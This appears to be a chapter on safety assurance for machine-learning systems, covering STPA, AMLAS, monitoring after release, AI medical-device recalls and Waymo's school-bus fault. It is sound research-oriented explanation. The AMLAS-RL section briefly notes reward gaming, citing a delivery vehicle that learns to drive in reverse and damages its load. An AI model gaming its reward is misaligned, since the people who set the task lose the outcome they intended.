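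The comparison comes first because it may show that the railway does not need a robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues connect it with the principle in British safety law that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. A railway can hardly show that it has met this standard if it never considered fixed cameras or drones. In another of the Manchester workshop's cases, the inspection of a room containing radioactive material, a study of ways to reduce risk led to the choice of a ground robot. The group discussing the rail robot raised theft, trespassers and the robot straying into areas where trains run, all of which people can foresee without a trained model.

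### Hazard analysis on a concept

In many older hazard analysis methods, engineers start from a list of parts and consider how each could fail, so these methods are of little use before the parts exist. In *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, Fleming and Leveson (2018) regard the weakness of existing tools at the concept stage as the main barrier to designing safety in from the beginning.

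System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts instead from how a system is controlled. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between parts that are all working. To look for such interactions, an analyst needs only a sketch of who or what controls what. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps, which can be tried on the track robot.

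The analysts first name the accident they want to prevent, which is a train running into a landslip. They also name the hazard that could lead to it, which is trains running on a blocked line. Next they draw the control loop. The office staff are the controller, the trains are the controlled process, and stopping the trains is the control action. The robot's reports are the feedback staff use to decide when to stop them.

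The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. STPA has four types, and each brings a different mistake to mind:

- Staff do not stop the trains when a landslip blocks the line.
- Staff stop a train where stopping is itself dangerous, such as below a slope that is still moving.
- Staff stop the trains too late, after one has entered the blocked stretch.
- Staff let the trains run again too soon, before anyone has cleared the line.

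The analysts then ask how each mistake could happen. Staff might fail to stop the trains because the detector missed the landslip. They might also fail to stop them because the robot lost its radio link in a deep cutting and turned back before reaching the landslip. The screen would show no alerts, and staff would take this to mean that the line was clear. A better detector would not prevent this second failure.

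The last step turns these scenarios into requirements. One could be that the screen shall show when the robot last inspected each 50 m of track, and shall never mark a stretch as clear if the robot has not inspected it since the last heavy rain. In a similar scenario, the robot reaches the cutting but mud covers its lens. This leads to a second requirement, that the detector must be able to report when an image is too unclear to classify. The developers then need training images labelled "unclear".

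*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that STPA can help anticipate. The blank screen involves all three. *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* (Leveson, 2020) recommends using the resulting requirements to help design the system's architecture. Leveson also credits STPA with finding, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to find only in operation. However, she helped create the method, and analysts can find only the scenarios they can imagine.

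Published studies mostly use STPA differently. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied it to systems with learned components, most often road vehicles, but also ships, drones and robots that work beside people. Twenty-nine modelled only the system in operation, and just four papers proposed a new architecture as a result of the analysis.

Qi and colleagues therefore extended STPA to cover development, and called the result DeepSTPA. They treat developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe control actions. Their example is an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error from a reward, a score that developers design. If the developers leave a secondary goal out of the reward, the trained brake may send the wrong signal. An analysis of the car in operation would show the wrong signal but not the omission that caused it. Qi and colleagues rate their own method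 as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but slower and more difficult. They do not count how many more real hazards it found.

### A preliminary safety case

The results of a concept-stage analysis can go into a preliminary safety case, which sets out the argument the team hopes to make and marks the evidence it does not have yet. Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram, which has a symbol for a claim that still needs support. For the track robot, part of the case might look like this:

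| Claim | Evidence still to be produced | Decision that should wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot is a safer way to inspect this line than fixed cameras or drones | Comparison of the risks to staff and trains | Funding the robot |
| The robot can stop before it reaches a person | Braking calculation for the steepest wet slope, then prototype trials | Ordering motors and brakes |
| The cameras can tell wet clay from shadow | Results from a few hundred trial images | Signing the camera contract |
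| Staff notice when the robot has skipped a stretch of track | Trial of the screen with office staff | Fixing the format of the robot's reports |

The last column is the reason for writing the case early, because it shows managers which decisions to hold back until the evidence arrives.

A preliminary case should also list its assumptions so that engineers can check later changes against them. According to the chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, safe designs often become unsafe when changes break the assumptions behind the original hazard analysis. The Manchester participants wanted the case to state assumptions about both the system's capabilities and its surroundings, and to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation.

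### The six stages of AMLAS

STPA and the preliminary safety case apply to any machine, while AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a process for the learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Safety engineers and developers carry out its six stages alongside development, and each stage adds a part to the component's safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a hypothetical car that has to recognise stop signs.

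During **scoping**, the team works out what the component must do for the whole car to be safe. It describes the car, its surroundings and the component's role, and writes requirements that apply whatever technology is used. In the example, the component must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. The team can still give part of the job to something else. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a conventional backup may reduce what the learned component has to achieve.

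**Safety requirements.** Next the team turns those needs into requirements that developers can train and test against. Paterson and colleagues combine all three into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects missed signs, false reports and badly placed boxes. The model must reach this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. The team uses expert review or simulation to show that a model meeting these requirements would make the car safe enough. If it would not, the team can change the measure before anyone trains a model to maximise it. The 0.90 minimum could well fail this check, because better-placed boxes might offset a rise in missed signs in the combined score. Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold is rarely enough, and expect the team to show that 0.90 satisfies all three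 original requirements.

**Data management.** The team then asks whether its data are good enough to teach and test that behaviour. It writes data requirements and the reasons for them, logs how it collected the data, and prepares separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. In the example, one requirement is to cover every viable combination of the listed conditions. With four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, there are up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The example team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It could also have collected more real images or decided to keep the car off the road in heavy rain.

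**Model learning.** The team has to justify the type of model it chose and how it trained the model. A development log records each choice with its reasons, and internal tests show how the candidate models perform. In the example, the developers save training time by starting from a network used in an autonomous truck. Several of the resulting models meet the limits, so the developers have to choose between one that misses fewer signs and one that raises fewer false alarms. A safety engineer can still influence that choice. False alarms are dangerous too, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

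Verification tests whether the chosen model works on data its developers have never seen. The verification data deliberately include a large share of difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. For some models and properties, engineers can also prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not change the model's answer, but such proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. Paterson and colleagues describe increasing the simulated fog until the model no longer meets its requirement. If real fog can be thicker than that, the team can collect more data, restrict the car to clearer weather or reject the model. The team could also replace the camera, but might then have to collect much of its data again.

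**Deployment.** Finally, the team checks whether the model still meets the requirements in the real car. It logs its assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, tests the installed component and plans how to monitor it. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model that stores its parameters less precisely. The engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer and can still choose a different one or delay the release.

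At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so if the railway's engineers never thought of the blank screen, even a flawless AMLAS case for the landslip detector would not cover it. The York programme has published a companion process, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes as a detailed process for a whole system's safety case.

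### Changes for reinforcement learning

The York researchers designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning from labelled data. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, usually in a simulator, and learns from the rewards that follow. Its actions determine the data it learns from, so there is no finished data set to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

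Scoping stays the same. In the second stage, the requirements may need little translation if the learned component controls the whole vehicle, because its behaviour is then the vehicle's. Engineers also have to judge sequences of actions, since a single turn of the wheels is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. The biggest change is in data management, where three plans replace the three data sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. The training plan covers, for example, which simulator to use and when each practice run ends. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they work.

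The development log has to include the reward, because a model can earn a high reward in ways nobody wanted. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load. After installation, engineers record each failure and the sequence of actions that led to it.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10% and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, hit the obstacle in fewer than 8% and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The developers therefore passed it to the verification team, which ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps.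 Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans.

The separate team found a weakness that random trials had missed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 250 trials and a measured success rate of 57.6%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 64%, so the shortfall could be chance. The developers' pass was equally uncertain, with a range of about 57% to 63%. The result for unsafe zones is firmer, because an average of 23.5 steps means that some missions exceeded the limit of 20. However, the developers' average of 15.9 did not show that every mission in their trials had stayed within that limit. If safety engineers and developers had agreed beforehand to count the missions that exceeded 20 steps, the vehicle might have failed the first test.

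### The working group's objectives

A team that does not want to follow a fixed process can work from a list of objectives instead. The working group whose plans Alexander and colleagues described in 2018 has since published several versions of such a list through the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network. The third, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022), has 44 objectives, which a team may meet in any order.

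Nineteen concern the computation, meaning the learned algorithm with its data, software and hardware. One is that the data capture the behaviour the algorithm should have. Eleven concern the architecture around it, which has to tolerate wrong outputs and unfamiliar inputs, among other things. The other fourteen cover the whole platform, such as a car, and here developers have to justify every behaviour they achieve with autonomy-related techniques. This justification is most useful at the concept stage, when a team can still choose a fixed rule instead of a learned component.

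For a less critical system, the group would accept less work on each objective but would not drop any objective. It also suggests that teams record the techniques they could have used but did not, with their reasons, so that an independent reviewer can see that each omission was deliberate.

After trying an earlier version on several projects, the group reworded one objective about safe behaviour and deleted another as unnecessary. It still says that the list has a stronger basis in theory than in practice and is not yet "proven through use". The list also does not cover when teams should approach a regulator. The group's next version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SASWG, 2024), leaves this out too, because the timing depends on the industry.

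### Applications and results

Teams have used AMLAS in health care, cars and aerospace. One application was the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what an unsafe treatment would be and how the model could contribute to it. They then turned the answers into specific requirements, including some for training.

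Another team built a complete AMLAS argument for a wildfire alert system around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. A third team applied the process to an emergency brake for pedestrians and stressed context, simulation and repeated passes through the stages. Paterson and colleagues count the braking study as independent evidence, which matters because most of what they report about AMLAS comes from its developers. For autonomy assurance more generally, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, announces a review of 26 projects that the York programme has run since 2018. The programme reviewed its own projects, however, and aimed to show how they had helped its partners.

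These applications show that teams can carry out the process and that it leads them to write requirements they might otherwise have left vague. They do not show that the process made the resulting systems safer, because none of the applications that Paterson and colleagues describe had a comparison project in which safety engineers joined late. Imrie and colleagues mention a study that comes close to being such a late project, which applied three AMLAS stages to the finished learned component of a small experimental vehicle. But they contrast only the two approaches, not their results, and nobody had built a second version of the vehicle with early engagement.

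Comparing existing projects would be difficult because a company that invites safety engineers in at the start may also have better developers, more money or more patient managers. Researchers could instead give many student or professional teams the same small task, such as building a warehouse robot. Some teams would have safety engineers from the first day, and others only after the model had been trained. The researchers would then count the hazards left in the finished robots. The results might not apply to an aircraft that takes ten years to develop.

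### The Collingridge dilemma

The most general objection to early engagement is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. When a design is still easy to change, safety engineers know least about it.

Machine learning makes hazards even harder to foresee early on. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers of generative AI discover many of a model's abilities after training it, so they cannot list all the hazards beforehand. Design teams can also miss hazards in narrower systems, as happened with an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The system went through AMLAS, but its use in clinical trials and clinics revealed new hazards. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too small an area on its map of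 the tissue. The team had to revisit its original hazard analysis.

Iteration is the usual response to this dilemma, but it is not enough on its own, because revising earlier decisions becomes harder as the project advances. Lee and colleagues want teams to start a safety case from early risk assessments, which set out the claims and the evidence they require, and to update it as test results arrive. In the prostate case, the early analysis gave the team something to revise. But a team that learns in the verification stage that its cameras are inadequate may have no money left to make the change, even though it knows what to change.

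A better reply is to plan the project so that the team learns what it needs to know before making the decisions that depend on it. A few hundred trial images can show whether the cameras are good enough before the contract is signed. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct, and a team can follow this advice for the parts it understands least, for example by mounting the cameras on a bracket that can also hold a LiDAR.

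Early analysis can also be worthwhile without finding every hazard. Relabelling the landslip detector's 200,000 images would take nearly 1,700 hours, so a 100-hour hazard analysis at the concept stage saves labour on average if it has more than a 6% chance of revealing a missing label that would otherwise force the team to relabel everything. This estimate leaves out any benefit from finding other hazards, but also the time the team will spend repeating the analysis when the concept changes. The dilemma is therefore much more serious for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody has settled, than for a landslip detector with one job on a known line.

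### Early constraints and the wrong design

Requirements set early can cause waste if the product later changes. Suppose a team decides in the first month that a car must detect stop signs from about 86 m away, the distance it needs to stop from 60 km/h with a one-second delay and gentle braking at 2 m/s². If the company later decides to sell a city shuttle that travels at 30 km/h, which needs only about 26 m, it may already have bought an expensive camera it does not need.

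AMLAS reduces this risk by not tying the first requirements to any particular technology. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a component that must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 m away. Developers can meet that requirement with a camera, a LiDAR or both. The requirement becomes specific to a model only in the next stage, for example as a limit on how far a bounding box may extend beyond the pedestrian.

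The team can safeguard numerical requirements differently, by stating each one provisionally, with its uncertainty and the assumption behind it. For the landslip detector, it might write that recall should be between 99% and 99.9%, assuming one patrol after each storm, and that it will set the final figure after testing the first 500 images. Anyone who later changes the patrol schedule can then see which requirement to reconsider. This works less well once a provisional number is in a supplier's contract, because the supplier has good reason to treat it as final.

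Safety engineers can also choose the wrong design by being too cautious. If they compare the robot with a perfect inspection, they may reject it, and staff would have to keep walking the line after earthquakes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest teams can base the acceptable risk on the performance of an existing system, which here would be the foot patrol. The patrol also misses some landslips and puts people in danger each time.

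### Advisers and assessors

An engineer who helps to choose a design may later be a poor judge of it. If she recommended the cameras, a finding that they cannot distinguish wet clay from shadow is partly a criticism of her own advice. She may also have absorbed the team's assumptions and no longer notice them. This objection is stronger the earlier she joins, because she will have shaped more of the design.

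To keep the assessment independent, one safety engineer advises the developers, proposes controls and helps write the safety case, and an assessor who has no part in the design judges the result. Lee and colleagues divide the work similarly, with developers building the safety case and government bodies or accredited third parties checking it. AMLAS also requires independent testing, partly to keep verification data from leaking into training.

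The assessor can still take part early without becoming a designer. When the preliminary safety case lists "results from a few hundred trial images", the assessor can say that summer images alone would not be convincing. That is a judgement about evidence, made early enough to affect the data collection. If the assessor recommends a particular camera, however, somebody else should assess that camera. Regulators who advise developers face the same conflict of interest.

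Separate people may still miss the same hazards. In the AMLAS-RL demonstration, the verification team wrote its own tests but worked from the same safety requirements, so it could not be expected to notice a hazard those requirements left out. An assessor therefore has to examine the hazard analysis as well as the test results. Separation also takes more staff, and a start-up with one safety engineer may have to hire its assessor from outside. In a larger company, separate job titles offer little protection if the adviser and assessor both report to the manager who wants to release the product.

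## How assurance lapses after release and how it is kept up

An assessor who accepts the track robot's safety case in March has judged one version of the detector, on one line, with one group of office staff. By November the operator may have changed all three. According to premise 4, changes after release, in the system or around it, make safety evidence expire, and how much expires depends on what has changed.

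### Changes that break a claim

A change after release usually breaks one claim in a safety case, along with whatever else depended on that claim. For the track robot, it could happen in these ways:

| What changes | Example | Claim that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A contractor lays paler ballast | The test images look like the line the robot patrols |
| Users | Office staff come to trust the robot and stop watching its video | Staff catch half of the landslips the detector misses |
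| Task | The railway ends foot patrols after earthquakes | People on foot look for collapsed track bed, so the robot needn't |
| Retraining | The maker reissues the detector with images of pale ballast | The detector reports 99.9% of wet-clay landslips |
| Other software | An update compresses the video to save bandwidth | The detector receives images as sharp as those in its tests |
| Learning in use | The robot adjusts its picture of normal track after each patrol | The model on the track is the one the engineers tested |

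The change in users could double the rate of unreported landslips even if nobody alters the robot. The earlier estimate of one a decade was based on staff catching half of the detector's misses. If they catch none, the estimate rises to one every five years.

Developers know about a retrained model or a software update before it reaches the track, so they can test it first. But nobody is obliged to tell them about pale ballast or inattentive staff. When a model learns in use, its developers have designed how it learns but do not see each change that results. A decline can also be hard to notice, because, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out, a model can get worse while its processor and memory use, which operators of ordinary software watch, stay normal.

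### Types of distribution shift

Different types of distribution shift need different remedies. Suppose a hospital uses a model to examine lung CT scans and flag patients who have a nodule (a small lump) that needs a follow-up scan. Suppose also that 10% of patients in testing had such a nodule, and that the model flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other patients.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the right answer for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, the hospital might buy a scanner that produces grainier images. A 7 mm nodule still needs a follow-up, but nobody has trained or tested the model on images like these, so the hospital no longer has evidence that it finds 90% of nodules there.

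Prior-probability shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the scans of patients with and without nodules, P(x|y), are unchanged. Suppose the hospital starts scanning people without symptoms, and the share with a nodule falls from 10% to 1%. Among 1,000 patients, the model used to flag 90 with a nodule and 90 without, so half of its flags were right. Now it flags 9 with a nodule and 99 without, so only one flag in twelve is right. The model still finds 90% of nodules, but a claim that radiologists will take its flags seriously is now doubtful.

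Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the right answer for the same input. If new guidelines raised the size at which a nodule needs a follow-up from 4 mm to 6 mm, the right answer for a 5 mm nodule would change from yes to no. The scans would look the same, but some of the labels in the training and test data would now be wrong.

A monitor that examines the images could detect the grain from the new scanner. The fall in the number of nodules would reduce the share of patients the model flags from 18% to about 11%. New guidelines would change neither the images nor the model's output, so someone would have to compare the model's answers with what doctors now decide. The grainy images require new training data, the rarer nodules may require only a different threshold for flagging, and the new guidelines require relabelling old scans. These shifts often happen together. For example, people without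 symptoms probably have smaller nodules as well as fewer of them.

### Turning assumptions into monitors

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers can prepare for such changes before release. They identify every assumption in the safety case that must stay true for the argument to hold. For each one, they decide what data would reveal a change, which sensor would record it, and what reading should trigger a response. For example, if the safety case for a speech recogniser states that the training data came from adults, the system needs a monitor that detects when a child is speaking.

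Another example is an object classifier that is right 87% of the time. This accuracy is acceptable in its safety case because the system is expected to meet a particular type of object only once in ten hours. A monitor can count how often the classifier reports that type of object. If the count rises well above one in ten hours, the risk was underestimated, even if the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

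A monitor of this kind alerts engineers that the safety case needs attention, whereas a runtime monitor might apply the brakes. It is hard to build for images, partly because there is no known correct answer during operation to compare with the model's. Picardi and colleagues suggest several ways around this. Engineers working on a farm drone with a six-channel camera may know from development that when three channels indicate a certain result, a fourth agrees 98% of the time. If agreement falls, something has probably changed. A car that reads a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway has probably misread the sign. A pedestrian who disappears between two video frames points to a fault in perception. A simple moisture sensor may be enough to detect fog.

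Engineers can also watch leading indicators, which are events that tend to come before accidents and happen more often. Picardi and colleagues mention emergency stops and the rate at which a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. For the track robot, one indicator could be how often office staff overrule the detector. Such figures need interpretation, because staff may overrule the detector less often either because it has improved or because they have stopped watching the video.

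### How long it takes to detect a doubled rate

Counting accidents is a slow way to find out whether a system has become more dangerous. Suppose a fleet of cars is known to have one serious event per million miles, and its operator wants to detect a doubling of this rate. If the events are independent, the number in ten million miles follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k events is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, where m is the expected number, which is 10 at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate.

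The operator has to choose how many events will raise an alarm. If it chooses 16, it will get a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and will catch a doubled rate about 84% of the time. An alarm at 12 events would catch a doubled rate 98% of the time, but would give a false alarm 30% of the time. An alarm at 20 would almost never be false, but it would miss a doubled rate nearly half the time.

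A fleet that drives two million miles a week takes five weeks to cover ten million miles. At the doubled rate, it would have about twenty serious events in that time, ten more than normal. An operator who runs the test ten times a year also has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal rate. If it has seen only ten events in an earlier ten million miles, the true rate could be between about half an event and nearly two events per million miles, and a doubling would be much harder to recognise. Rarer accidents take longer to detect, and for one that happens once in 100 million miles, the same test needs a billion miles, which would take this fleet almost ten years. By then the operator would have replaced the software many times.

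Counting near misses shortens the wait. If there are fifty near misses for every serious event, the fleet should have ten near misses in 200,000 miles, which it drives in less than a day. But the count is useful only if it rises and falls with the number of accidents. An update that made the cars less cautious could reduce hard braking, and so the count of near misses, while making crashes more likely.

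### Dynamic safety cases

An alarm does little good if nobody then changes the safety case. In a dynamic safety case, claims are linked to data from operation, so that a change in the data reopens the claims that depend on it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a version for a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It would work like this:

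1. During design, engineers mark each claim that depends on later evidence, and record what to monitor and how much effort new evidence would take.
2. In operation, monitors check the assumptions and update a confidence score for each claim.
3. If an assumption fails, or a score falls below a set threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim.
4. After a change to the robot, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They replace the missing evidence in an order that depends on effort and on how critical each claim is for safety.

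The track robot's operator could test the claim that office staff catch half of landslips by inserting recorded landslips into the live video once a month. If staff caught only three of twenty, the claim would be reopened, and the railway could retrain them or send people to check the line on foot.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage, in which software rewrites part of the argument when the results of a mathematical check change. They cite earlier findings that people mostly maintain safety cases by hand, that this is expensive and error-prone, and that estimates of a change's impact tend to be too pessimistic. When an estimate is too pessimistic, engineers redo evidence that was still good. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests keeping a versioned description of what each learned component assumes and delivers, and revising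 it as the model, data and operating conditions change.

There is little evidence that such tools work over many years. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit machine learning in use, not all of them about safety. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic conditions or over a long period.

### Transfer assurance after retraining

When a monitor shows that a model no longer suits its surroundings, developers usually retrain it. Picardi and colleagues write that, under current practice, developers would then have to repeat the whole AMLAS process for the new model. They propose "transfer assurance", which keeps the parts of the safety case that the change did not affect. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers retrain some layers of a network and leave the others fixed.

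The process begins when a monitor raises an alert or a developer wants to improve the model. People who understand the safety case then work out which claims the change affects, a task Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do. Sometimes a new operating limit is enough, and the model can stay as it is. Otherwise the team retrains the model on a mixture of old and new data, because a network trained only on new data can forget what it learned before. The team then repeats the affected AMLAS stages and revises the safety case and the monitors.

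Suppose the landslip detector needs retraining for pale ballast. The robot's task has not changed, so the work from the scoping stage is still valid. The safety requirements need one more condition, and the data requirements need more images. The team has to repeat its old tests, but it can reuse the 3,000 wet-clay landslips in the test set, which may have taken years to collect.

Transfer assurance is weakest at deciding what a change affects, because entanglement makes the effects of retraining hard to predict, as Picardi and colleagues acknowledge. A team can therefore keep its requirements and test data more safely than its test results. The approach is still a concept with open problems, so it is unclear how much work it would save on a real system.

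### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits the harm from faults that testing missed. The new version first runs in the background, on recorded data or in vehicles it does not control, and engineers compare its decisions with those of the old version. The developer then gives it control of a few vehicles, watches the leading indicators, and adds more vehicles in steps. The old and new versions should run in the same places during the same weeks, so that bad weather affects both.

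A small first stage can reveal only common faults. If 5% of the fleet in the earlier example gets the new software, those cars drive 100,000 miles a week. At the normal rate they would have one serious event in ten weeks, so it would take months to detect a doubling of that rate.

If an indicator crosses a preset limit, the developer can roll back to the old version. This makes the old evidence valid again, provided nothing else has changed since, but it also brings back any faults the new version had corrected. Rollback does not help when the problem comes from a change in the surroundings, because the old model was not trained on the pale ballast either.

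### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices provide some of the few statistics on what happens after release. Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require the maker to test them prospectively on people. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared a list of 950 such devices with the recall database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, 79 of which (43%) came within a year of clearance. This is about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

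The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. About 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year, and a few devices with many recalls each account for much of the total. Many of the devices had been on the market only a short time, so any recall they had was bound to be early, which probably inflates the 43%. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

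The causes of the recalls fit late discovery of existing faults better than lapsed assurance. Makers attributed 109 recalls to wrong diagnoses or measurements, 44 to delayed or lost functions, and 27 to physical or biochemical hazards, which leaves only two for changes made after release. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which also suggests that faults were present from the start and that better testing might have revealed them. However, a maker could have recorded a "diagnostic error" when the cause was a hospital's new scanner, and the study left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls.

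Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found further signs of a mismatch between devices and their users. Of 903 devices, 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. For 31 devices, regulators' databases in the United States and Europe contained reports of usage problems, such as people not using the software as its maker expected. Twelve of these devices were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that usage problems more than tripled the risk of recall, but the uncertainty range extended from no effect to almost eleven times the risk. It is also unclear from the reports whether users had changed their habits or the maker had misjudged them from the start. Both studies drew on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, so they do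 not independently confirm each other.

The devices are therefore a better argument for watching systems after release than for the claim that good evidence goes out of date.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The school bus fault in Waymo's robotaxis, which the company tried to correct in November 2025, is a clearer case of evidence going out of date. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

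Waymo had not changed the feature itself, but any evidence that the feature was safe around school buses depended on the old prediction method and no longer applied under the new one. A regression test in which a car waits a long time for a school bus might have revealed the fault, but the filing does not mention one.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in these events traced the cause. The first cars received corrected software on 5 November, about six weeks after the first known event, and the last on 17 November. In December, Waymo decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations.

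Outsiders also found that Waymo vehicles were passing stopped school buses. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). An incident in Atlanta also led the Austin school district to check the cameras on its own buses. None of the district's bus drivers had reported anything, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November.

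Waymo's 12 citations can account for at most 12 of those 19. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, a period that began before the August release (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The release therefore probably explains only some of the violations. Others may have had causes that existed before it, which would make them cases of late discovery.

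After the correction, at least four more violations had occurred in Austin by late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. One incident after the correction had a different cause from the fault that Waymo had corrected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in the preliminary findings of *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no. The robotaxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, as did five cars with human drivers.

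Here the software had stopped correctly, and the claim that failed was about the human assistant. Tests of the driving software alone could not have supported that claim. Engineers would also have had to test what the assistant could see on the screen and how often assistants gave the wrong answer.

The Austin district had asked Waymo in November to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, a senior officer in the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo responded to such criticism by saying that its cars do better than people around school buses, and cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Human drivers far outnumber robotaxis, so that total does not show which is more likely to pass a school bus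 illegally.

Failures this rare make it hard to prove that a correction has worked. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose the number is 3,000, and that the corrected software still fails once in 5,000 encounters. A test of 1,000 encounters would have an 82% chance of finding no failure, yet the fleet would pass a stopped bus about once every twelve days.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened its inquiry into the correction, which covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. That suggests later changes helped, though the period includes the summer holidays and violations are cited only if someone notices them. As of early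 December NHTSA had not announced a finding. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so it should finish in early 2027.

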